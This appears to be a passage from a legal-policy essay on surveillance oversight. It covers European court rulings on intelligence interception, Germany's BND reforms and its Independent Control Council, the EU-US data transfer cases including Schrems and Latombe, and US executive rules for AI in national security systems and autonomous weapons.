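*Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023) concerned an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin whose complaints a British tribunal had refused to examine because they lived outside the country. The government argued that people abroad were outside its jurisdiction under the Convention. The Strasbourg court disagreed, reasoning that British agencies intercepted, searched and used communications in Britain, so the interference happened there, wherever the sender was. It compared this to searching someone's house while they are out of the country. The reasoning does not settle whether a state has jurisdiction under the Convention when its agency intercepts messages on foreign soil.

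*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a law that required messaging services to store everyone's communications and help the security service decrypt them. The security service had ordered Telegram to help it read the encrypted chats of six terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it could not without weakening encryption for everyone. The Court held that such a duty was disproportionate because it would affect every user, not just the six suspects. Russia had left the Convention by then and was unlikely to comply. The ruling may matter more in Britain, where Apple can use it as a strong argument against a notice aimed at its encrypted backups.

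The Court has given states more leeway where people can contest surveillance in open court. In *Ships Waste Oil Collector v. the Netherlands* (2025), the Grand Chamber accepted that Dutch prosecutors could give wiretap material to the competition regulator without a judge's prior approval, since the companies could challenge the transfer afterwards. But that case involved a criminal wiretap, and its targets knew about it by the time they sued, whereas people whose messages an intelligence agency has passed to an ally usually never find out.

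### Why German rights apply abroad

A 2016 law let Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercept communications between foreigners abroad. Legislators assumed that the German constitution, the Basic Law, did not protect those people. This assumption worked much like a scope exclusion for foreigners, though no clause stated one. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, most of them foreigners, challenged the law with help from a German civil liberties group.

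In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) rejected the assumption that fundamental rights bind the German state only within its borders. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law binds all German state authority to fundamental rights and mentions no territorial limit. The judges traced this breadth to the drafters' response to Nazi tyranny. They also argued that because communications now constantly cross borders, rights that stopped at the frontier would not keep pace with the state's growing reach.

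The court answered the objection that Germany should not extend its constitution to other countries by explaining that the ruling binds only German authorities. It gives Germany no power over anyone abroad and leaves other states free to defend themselves against German spying. This is a good answer, and it would work for any country whose constitution limits its own government.

Parliament's mistake also made the law invalid on formal grounds. Under the Basic Law, a statute that restricts certain rights must name them, and Parliament had not named the secrecy of telecommunications because it thought no such right was involved. The court wrote that this omission had let Parliament avoid a public debate about the surveillance.

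### What the constitutional court required

The judges allowed the BND to continue searching foreign communications without suspicion of particular people. They called this an exceptional power and justified it partly on the grounds that the BND gathers information but cannot arrest anyone or otherwise act on what it learns, so a person whose messages it reads is less likely to suffer directly. They therefore required that the power belong to "an authority that lacks operational powers".

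The new law had to define the purposes of surveillance, limit the volume of data and filter out communications of Germans and people in Germany. It also had to protect intimate conversations and confidential ones, such as those between journalists and their sources. The BND could keep traffic data for at most six months.

The BND could share personal data only if the recipient needed it to protect a particularly weighty interest and there were signs of an identifiable danger or a well-founded suspicion of a crime. It could report to the federal government under looser rules if the reports served only to inform policy. Before sending data abroad, it had to establish that the recipient would respect the rule of law. If an ally supplied search terms for the BND to run automatically, the BND had to check both the terms and the matches.

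The most original part of the judgment is its requirement for two kinds of independent oversight. People abroad can hardly ever sue, because they will almost never learn that the BND has read their messages, and the oversight is meant to make up for this. One body must resemble a court, with members as independent as judges and the power to make binding decisions. Another must be able to inspect any part of the process, including the software, on its own initiative and object to what it finds.

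Under the *third party rule*, an intelligence service that receives information from an ally does not pass it on without the ally's consent. Germany had used the rule to withhold information from a parliamentary inquiry. The constitutional court noted that the rule is based on agreements between services and is not binding law. It told the government to arrange those agreements and design the oversight bodies so that allies would no longer count the overseers as third parties.

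### The Independent Control Council

The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed a new BND law in March 2021, and the *Unabhängiger Kontrollrat*, or Independent Control Council, began work in January 2022. Its judicial arm has six members, drawn mainly from experienced federal judges. A parliamentary panel elects them for a single term of 12 years, which gives them little reason to please the government. The members must approve the BND's main surveillance orders before it acts, except in urgent cases, and the BND has to obey their decisions.

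The Council's administrative arm employs full-time staff who inspect how the BND collects, filters and shares data. They can enter the BND's premises and examine its systems. If the administrative arm objects to a practice and the BND will not change it, the judicial arm can decide the matter. On paper, this is stronger than the old British arrangement, in which a commissioner could only recommend changes.

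Much less is known about how well the Council works. Its decisions are secret, so outsiders cannot readily compare the orders it has approved with those it has refused. Thorsten Wetzling, a researcher on intelligence oversight, asked Parliament in 2021 to strengthen the Council's independence. By February 2024 he was arguing for reform in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* (Wetzling, 2024).

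The federal data protection commissioner, who also supervised the BND, sued after it denied her information. The Chancellery, which supervises the BND, had told her that the Council had priority. According to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*, the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not sue. It did not decide where her role ended and the Council's began, so the BND could use the existence of one overseer as a reason to refuse information to the other.

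### The 2026 reform

Parliament has since chosen to rely mainly on the Council. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag voted 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to rewrite German intelligence law. It acted partly because the constitutional court had given legislators until the end of 2026 to fix the BND's rules on communications between Germany and other countries. The government also wanted to depend less on foreign services, whose tips had helped stop several attacks in Germany. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, complained that it had ten days to comment on a 707-page draft.

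The Council takes over the functions of the G10 Commission, which satisfied the Strasbourg court in 1978, and the oversight that now belongs to the data protection commissioner. The case for this is reasonable, since one body can follow an operation from start to finish, and the Council can issue binding decisions where the commissioner could only object. In the BfDI's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2024), the commissioner warned that the change would waste expertise her office had built over many years. The British record gives her opposition some support, because a second overseer there caught what the first had missed. It took a separate tribunal to find the errors that an inspector had overlooked in the section 94 directions.

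The larger problem is that the BND would no longer only gather information. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* describes an August bill that would let it disable state-linked hackers' servers and, in defined threat situations, sabotage weapons facilities abroad, with the Council's approval. These powers are hard to reconcile with the 2020 judgment, which justified suspicionless surveillance partly because the BND lacked operational powers. The government can argue that they are narrow exceptions for grave threats. But the bill would also let the BND keep traffic data for up to 12 months, twice the limit the judges had set.

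Late amendments required prior approval for the BND's secret entry into homes and slightly strengthened oversight. In *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, Leisegang and Biselli (2026) expected the approval requirement to have little effect and reported that experts still thought the reform would end up before the constitutional court.

The reform also expressly permits the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, to use AI for data analysis and to match faces against images online, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The 2020 judgment already sets a standard for such tools in foreign surveillance by requiring legal rules on data analysis and overseers who can examine the BND's software and, where necessary, develop their own. If the Council hires inspectors with the necessary skills, they could therefore test whether a model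 that selects messages for analysts also selects protected conversations with journalists.

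## Transatlantic data transfers and foreign review of US surveillance

No European court can give orders to the NSA, but the CJEU can make it much harder for companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The US government has twice made new promises about surveillance to keep those transfers going.

The EU's power to review US surveillance comes from its rules on exporting personal data. Companies can send personal data to a country outside the EU without extra safeguards only if the European Commission has issued an *adequacy decision* for that country. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as a finding that the country protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider the country's national security laws as well as its rules for business. But the GDPR largely exempts the EU's own intelligence agencies,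 so the Commission examines American surveillance more closely than French surveillance, which gives American complaints about a double standard some force.

### Safe Harbour and the first *Schrems* case

The first deal, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. American companies that signed up promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the European Commission treated their data protection as adequate. They could depart from the principles "to the extent necessary" for national security, public interest or law enforcement. The word "necessary" formally limited this exception, but the deal made nobody responsible for applying that limit to the NSA.

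After the Snowden leaks in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to a country where the NSA could obtain it. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already approved Safe Harbour.

In October 2015, in *Schrems I*, the CJEU declared the Commission's decision invalid. It read the security clause as letting US security demands override the privacy principles without limit. The Commission had identified no US rules restricting the resulting surveillance and no effective legal remedy against it. The Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the *essence* of the right to private life. This is about the most serious finding it can make, because no security benefit can justify violating a right's essence.

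### Privacy Shield and its ombudsperson

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016 and kept its security clause almost word for word. The US government added written assurances about its surveillance and made a senior State Department official the ombudsperson for Europeans' complaints about it. Schrems revised his complaint, and in July 2020 the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield too, in *Schrems II*.

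Some of the defects concerned proportionality. The Court found no limits in Section 702 on the power to target foreigners for foreign intelligence, and noted that the surveillance court approved yearly programmes instead of individual targets. Under Executive Order 12333, which governs most American spying abroad, the NSA could also tap undersea cables carrying data to the United States without judicial review. A 2014 presidential directive promised foreigners some protection, but they couldn't enforce it in court, and it didn't limit bulk collection clearly enough. The Court concluded that the surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary.

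The other defects concerned redress. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal, and could not issue decisions that bound the intelligence agencies. A European with a valid complaint therefore had no independent body that could make the NSA stop the surveillance.

The CJEU gave companies no transition period. They could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but they had to check whether American law would let the recipient honour the contract, and stop sending data if it would not. This made the ruling expensive for business and gave the US government a reason to negotiate again.

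### The 2022 order

President Biden responded with *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which allows agencies to collect signals intelligence only for 12 listed objectives. Some are specific, such as protecting against terrorism or espionage, but others are very broad, such as understanding "transnational threats that impact global security", which include climate change and political instability. The order also forbids collection meant to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage.

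Agencies may use data they collect in bulk for only six purposes: countering terrorism and hostage-taking, espionage and sabotage, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, threats to American or allied personnel, and transnational crime. Before collecting in bulk, they must determine that they can't reasonably obtain the information through targeted collection. But the president can add objectives to either list, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

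An agency must also determine that a particular collection activity is necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority, and must consider less intrusive sources, such as diplomatic or public ones. Collection must be proportionate, taking account of the privacy of "all persons, regardless of their nationality". An agency can keep a foreigner's information only if it could keep comparable information about an American.

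The CJEU had asked for these words, but American officials decide what they mean. The order also preserves every collection technique that existing law permits, as long as agencies follow the new rules. It changed how agencies had to justify their surveillance more than it changed what they could do.

Complaints follow four steps:

1. A person in the EU complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to Washington. The person does not have to show that an American agency collected their data.
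2. The civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order a remedy, such as deleting data or recalling an intelligence report.
3. Either the complainant or an intelligence agency can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the officer's decision. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government. A special advocate with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interests.
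4. A panel of three judges decides, and the agencies must obey.

The officer and the judges can correct what happened to one complainant, but they can't strike down a whole programme. The order requires them to tailor the remedy narrowly.

The order also explicitly ties access to its complaint route to commercial data transfers. A country's residents can use the route only if the attorney general designates the country. To qualify, the country must allow, or be expected to allow, commercial data transfers to the United States, and its laws must protect Americans' data from its own intelligence services. The attorney general can withdraw the designation if the transfers stop.

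### What a complainant is told

People who complain about US surveillance learn very little from the reply, which neither confirms nor denies that they were surveilled. It tells them that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to a decision requiring a remedy. Someone whose data the NSA collected unlawfully and then deleted gets the same reply as someone whose data it never had.

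A complainant who applies to the review court must therefore ask it to overturn a decision without knowing what the decision was. The special advocate can read the file but faces restrictions on talking to the complainant. After the court rules, the complainant again receives an answer that covers both possible outcomes without saying which one occurred.

The decisions are classified, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026. The order requires the Commerce Department to ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified anything about a complaint, and the first check is due by October 2027. Until then, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the court is strict or has ever ruled for a complainant.

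The reply is uniform because a spy who received a clear "yes" would learn that the NSA was watching. But the British tribunal had the same concern and still published its reasoning on section 94. The American court could presumably publish its interpretation of "necessary" and "proportionate" without naming anybody.

### *Latombe* and the appeal

The Commission accepted the American changes and approved a third deal, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul that approval. He sued as a private citizen whose data went to the United States. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

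Latombe argued that the review court depended on the executive. The attorney general had created it by regulation, as the US Department of Justice records in the court's rules of procedure, while EU law requires a tribunal "previously established by law". According to Chambers' *EU General Court upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, the General Court answered that this requirement exists to protect independence, so a foreign body with equivalent guarantees can meet it without a statute.

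The General Court found those guarantees in the rules on appointment and dismissal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection des données* (2025), a press release on the judgment, only the attorney general can dismiss the judges, and only for cause. Neither the attorney general nor the agencies may improperly influence their work. The General Court also stressed that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend its approval if the law changes.

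That is a reasonable test of whether someone can pressure a judge, but a weaker test of whether the protection will last. Schrems objected in *EU-US Data Transfers*, a response from noyb, the privacy group he founded, that the court's independence rests on a presidential order rather than a law. The order's independence clause also restrains the attorney general but does not mention the president.

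The other main dispute was whether an independent body had to approve bulk collection in advance, as Latombe argued. The General Court ruled that *Schrems II* did not require this and that review afterwards was enough. The CJEU's 2020 retention ruling gives that answer some support, since it allowed general retention orders to be reviewed later. The Strasbourg judgment in *Big Brother Watch* supports Latombe's position, because it required independent approval at the outset.

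Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, criticises the judges for drawing mainly on *Big Brother Watch* while treating the CJEU's stricter intelligence rulings as irrelevant. The judges adopted Strasbourg's leniency towards intelligence agencies but, oddly, left out the main safeguard attached to it, advance approval. The Data Protection Review Court is a poor substitute because it examines only individual complaints, so it never reviews a bulk operation that nobody complains about.

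Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds, which challenge the rules on dismissing judges, the lack of a statute, the lack of prior authorisation and the president's power to change the purposes of bulk collection in secret. The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The CJEU might never reach these questions because, as Nash (2025) points out in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, the General Court did not decide whether Latombe had standing, and the CJEU could dismiss the case on that ground.

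The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider anything President Trump did after returning to office. Allioui regards this as a departure from the CJEU's approach. Nash attributes it to the type of lawsuit, since an action to annul a decision tests whether the decision was lawful when the Commission made it. In a case that starts with a complaint to a national regulator, as both *Schrems* cases did, a court could consider later events. Schrems said in August 2026 that his lawyers were drafting one, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

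### What has changed in Washington

The order requires the attorney general to consult the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, when choosing the review court's judges. It also "encourages" the board to review the agencies' procedures and to check every year whether the complaint system works. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

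The PCLOB's staff still published its *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025) that September, with a statement by a remaining member, Beth Williams. But the General Court had relied on a bipartisan board, and a staff report is a weaker check. The loss matters more than the word "encourages" suggests, because every decision is classified and the board's annual review was the public's best chance of learning whether complaints got a fair hearing.

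In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework (*Trump v. Slaughter*). noyb responded with a piece titled *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and in July the EU's data protection authorities, through their joint board, asked the European Commission to review the framework. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, replied at a conference that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side, not government access to data. She is right about the FTC's role, but if a president can remove an official protected by statute, the protection that an executive order gives the review court's judges looks weak.

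The lapse of Section 702 affects the arrangement less directly. The 2022 order covers signals intelligence generally, so its limits and complaint route did not lapse with the statute. If the remaining directives expire without a replacement, the government will lose its main means of compelling companies such as Facebook to hand over foreigners' messages, the practice Schrems originally complained about.

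Any collection that moved abroad as a result would come under Executive Order 12333, which the CJEU criticised in 2020 for its lack of judicial review. Nash warns that an agency able to collect data without a company's help could avoid the framework. Europeans would then depend even more on a complaint system whose oversight body has lost most of its members.

### Safeguards that a president can withdraw

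Outside pressure probably won real concessions from the United States. In 2015 a European had no effective legal remedy against American surveillance. By 2023 the agencies had binding rules that mentioned foreigners' privacy, and a body outside the intelligence services could order them to delete a foreigner's data. Congress had not required any of this. The timing strongly suggests that the CJEU was responsible, since each set of concessions followed a ruling that had put the transfers at risk.

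The objection is that a president can revoke the order at any time. Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term, but not this one. Nash thinks revocation is unlikely unless a president wants to end the adequacy decision. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026, and without it they would face higher costs and less legal clarity. A US trade official was still publicly defending the framework that month.

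The promises have held up better than their legal form would suggest, but commercial pressure protects some parts of them more than others. Revoking the order would put the deal at immediate risk, whereas the United States has so far faced no consequences for leaving a watchdog's seats empty. A president who wanted to weaken the safeguards quietly could leave the order in place but neglect its supervision, or add a secret purpose for bulk collection.

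The pressure on Washington also depends on judges. The Commission approved all three deals, including the two that the CJEU struck down, and it has its own reasons to avoid interrupting transfers. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) notes that the appeal could greatly affect companies that rely on the Commission's approval. If the CJEU upholds *Latombe* on the merits, Washington will have less reason to offer further concessions.

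Latombe's only argument about AI was that the United States lacked a general rule against companies making important decisions about people solely by automated means. The General Court answered that the GDPR often still applies to such companies, and that American laws on matters such as credit, housing and employment cover most of the rest. It did not consider how intelligence agencies use AI. The 2022 order would limit what an agency's model could do with Europeans' intercepted data, but the United States has not promised anything about how the agency tests the model in return for access to the EU's data.

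## Separate US rules for national security systems, from computer security to military AI

Most of the rules for AI in American military and intelligence computers also exist only because a president signed them. The general rules for AI in the federal government exclude those computers, so the White House has written separate rules for them. President Biden issued the first full set in October 2024, and President Trump replaced it with a looser set in June 2026.

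The exclusion follows a distinction Congress made in the 1980s, during a dispute over who should set security standards for government computers. The separate rules for computer security now treat the civilian standards as a minimum, but the separate AI rules have no such minimum.

### Keeping the NSA out of civilian computers

The legal distinction between national security systems and other federal systems began as a purchasing rule. In 1981 Congress passed the Warner Amendment, which exempted some military computers from the usual procedures for buying federal computers. The exemption covered computers used for intelligence, codes, command of forces, weapons and other critical missions, but not those used for routine business such as payroll.

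Three years later, President Reagan gave the military a role in civilian computing. His National Security Decision Directive 145, signed in September 1984, made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The directive covered classified information and unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, signed a policy that defined "sensitive" information broadly enough to include economic and agricultural data.

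Members of Congress and database companies objected to giving a secretive military agency so much influence over civilian information. The White House withdrew the 1986 policy the following year, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards (soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), responsible for security standards for most unclassified federal computers. The NSA could advise the bureau, but kept authority only over classified systems and those covered by the Warner Amendment. President George H. W. Bush built on this division in July 1990 with National Security Directive 42, which made the NSA's director the national manager for "national security systems" alone.

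So the exclusion originally protected civilians from a security agency and also freed the agency from civilian rules. Protecting civilians is a better reason than most for a scope exclusion, but it has no bearing on how strict the separate rules for national security systems should be.

### What counts as a national security system

The definition is now in section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code. An information system that an agency uses, or that someone else runs on its behalf, qualifies if it meets any of six tests:

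1. It involves intelligence activities.
2. It involves cryptologic activities related to national security.
3. It involves the command and control of military forces.
4. It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
5. It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.
6. Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The statute excludes "routine administrative and business applications", including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but this exception limits only the fifth test. Civilian rules therefore cover an Army payroll program on an ordinary network, but probably not one that runs entirely on a classified network. The definition also has no word like the EU AI Act's "exclusively", so a whole system can qualify even if it serves both intelligence and ordinary office work.

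The sixth test may matter most for AI. In May 2026, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. A model that drafts travel memos on such a network would probably fall outside the civilian AI rules, just like one that suggests targets.

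### AI policy borrows the line

Trump's Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies. It excluded AI in "defense or national security systems" and let agencies decide which systems qualified. For those systems, agencies were still supposed to follow the principles that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted for their own AI.

In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the White House budget office to write binding rules for the government's AI. It excluded national security systems from those rules but directed officials to prepare a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

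The budget office issued its rules, M-24-10, in March 2024 and excluded AI used as a component of a national security system. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 the budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which has the same exclusion. The new memorandum puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but keeps much of the old one's substance. An agency that uses AI for "high-impact" decisions, such as who gets a public benefit, must generally test it first, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to contest the result.

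### Two sets of rules for military and intelligence AI

In October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the separate memorandum his order had called for. Its accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Both documents stayed in force for more than a year after Trump revoked the order.

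On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A detailed list, including tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights | Censorship, ideological bias, "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
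| High-impact uses | A list of uses that needed extra safeguards | No list |
| Checks before use | Risk assessment, realistic testing, and review by officials who had not developed the system | Testing, with standard methods to follow |
| Records | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses | No inventory |
| Exceptions | An agency's chief AI officer could waive minimum practices in writing | An agency head can keep working for up to a year with a company whose contract should end |
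| Power of AI companies | No comparable rule | No company may be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval |

Banning "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" adds little to existing law. Some of the 2024 prohibitions had the same weakness, because they forbade only "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people. But others covered conduct the law might otherwise allow. Agencies could not use AI to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

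Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use a model to classify people as suspected terrorists, in a way that could affect their liberty or their jobs. The 2024 framework treated this as a high-impact use. Before relying on the model, the agency had to weigh its benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. The agency then had to train its operators, keep a human overseeing the decisions and put the model in its inventory. NSPM-11 requires the agency to test the model and obey the law, and holds the agency's head accountable. The memorandum itself does not require a written assessment of this use or any record of it.

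NSPM-11 does require more in one respect, because agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt, whatever its use, is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. These are the right properties to require if the worry is that an AI system will pursue something its operators never intended. But the memorandum sets no thresholds for them, and nobody outside the executive has to confirm that a system has them.

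The clause on companies could also work against safety, because a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a deployed model would need the government's approval before switching the model off or materially changing it. The approval might come quickly, but the memorandum sets no procedure for such an emergency. The clause followed a contract dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Its stated purpose is to stop a supplier from cutting off a tool that soldiers depend on, which is a legitimate concern.

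NSPM-11 is strictest about suppliers. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They must personally report any exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The ban on unlawful surveillance has no comparable reporting duty. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the contract rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

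### The arguments for and against the change

To justify replacing NSM-25, NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", dependence on single suppliers and making it hard for soldiers to adopt the most advanced technology. It says competitors meanwhile pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. The White House fact sheet adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

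The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, since every assessment takes time and people. A long review could leave analysts using a much weaker model than the public has. The claim that risk assessments and a list of prohibited uses made agencies dependent on one supplier is less convincing. The Pentagon reached its agreements with eight companies in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force.

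EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes the main case against the change. Its stronger objection is that NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect rights without specifying how, and puts nothing in place of the 2024 framework. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when noncitizens in the United States have rights too. This matters less, because the memorandum also requires agencies to follow the Constitution, and a memorandum can't take away constitutional rights.

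Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more sympathetic. It counts the promises on censorship, bias and surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy document, and notes that NSPM-11 keeps its predecessor's emphasis on human accountability. But it calls the enforcement mechanisms "thin" because compliance depends entirely on commanders and agency heads.

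The 2024 framework also depended heavily on agency officials, but it was stronger because it told them what to check and created records that an inspector general, a congressional committee or a later administration could use. An adequate parallel regime needs a comparable duty and a check from outside the agency. The framework came close on the duty but fell short on the outside check. NSPM-11 falls short on both, at least until agencies write the rules it calls for.

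The memorandum gave officials until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex was due the same day. The policy should "maximize consistency" with the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Depending on how officials interpret those words, it could restore impact assessments and monitoring for many uses, or restore almost nothing.

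The Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence were also due to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, and a joint strategy for managing the systems' risks, by 3 October. The annex is secret, the memorandum does not require the governance policy to be public, and officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". Outsiders may therefore struggle to learn what these documents require, even if officials finished them on time.

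### Why computer security kept its floor

A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed NSPM-12, on computer security. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) rescinds a 2022 Biden memorandum and National Security Directive 42, which had lasted almost 36 years. It keeps the NSA's director as national manager and re-establishes the interagency committee that sets the rules for these systems.

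NSPM-12 requires national security systems to "meet or exceed" the protection in NIST's standards unless the committee decides otherwise, so the civilian standard applies by default. Under NSPM-11, by contrast, the civilian AI rules apply to these systems only as far as whoever writes a later policy thinks appropriate.

NSPM-12 also requires each agency to keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The NSA's director can issue emergency directives, and agencies must report incidents above set thresholds. The committee had to create a working group to settle which systems in civilian agencies are national security systems, which suggests that the distinction is still unclear after four decades.

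The two memoranda probably differ because of who suffers when something goes wrong. If a foreign spy breaks into a military network, the military is the victim, so its leaders have a strong reason to want strict rules. If a model wrongly marks someone as a terrorist, the harm falls mostly on that person, who has no influence over the agency. NSM-25, the AI memorandum, lasted about 19 months. Executive rules seem to last when the agencies they bind want them, so a memorandum is a reasonable way to set password standards but a poor way to protect civil liberties.

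The computer security rules also have more support in statute than the AI rules do. Congress has made the head of every agency that runs a national security system responsible for protecting that system's information, and has left most of the detail to the president. It has not enacted a similarly general duty to assess the risks of AI in these systems. NSPM-11, like most such documents, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

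### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets separate rules for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. NSPM-11 ordered another update by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This allows a commander to study the area, decide to launch a weapon and then let it find and attack targets by itself, without a person approving each shot. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", which suggests tighter control than the text requires.

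Three senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need".

It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019, seven years after the directive introduced it, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that was both autonomous and lethal enough, or perhaps the Pentagon had waived the review. The review could still have had an effect if designers avoided proposing weapons that would trigger it.

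Opinion on the update is divided. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain, among other things, how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, according to Gallego's office. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Reliability helps prevent a drone from attacking its own side, but it gives less protection against a weapon that accurately hits the wrong target because of bad intelligence.

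Definitions could matter as much as the review because they affect which weapons need senior approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's terms instead of starting again. Either approach could change which weapons need that approval, even if the directive's language on human judgment stayed the same.

No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued work on an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation the Pentagon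 wants, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### What Congress has written into law

Congress usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Recent acts have mostly required the Pentagon to report on its own rules. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how the reporting duties on Directive 3000.09 grew:

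- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.
- The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days when the Pentagon waives the directive.

The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* shows that the waiver notice is now a permanent part of the US Code. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends the waiver.

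These duties are useful, and a new president can't revoke them unilaterally. Even if the Pentagon kept a new version of the directive from the public, it would still have to brief the committees. But the acts don't prevent changes to the directive. The Pentagon could delete the requirement for human judgment, explain why, and comply fully with the reporting law.

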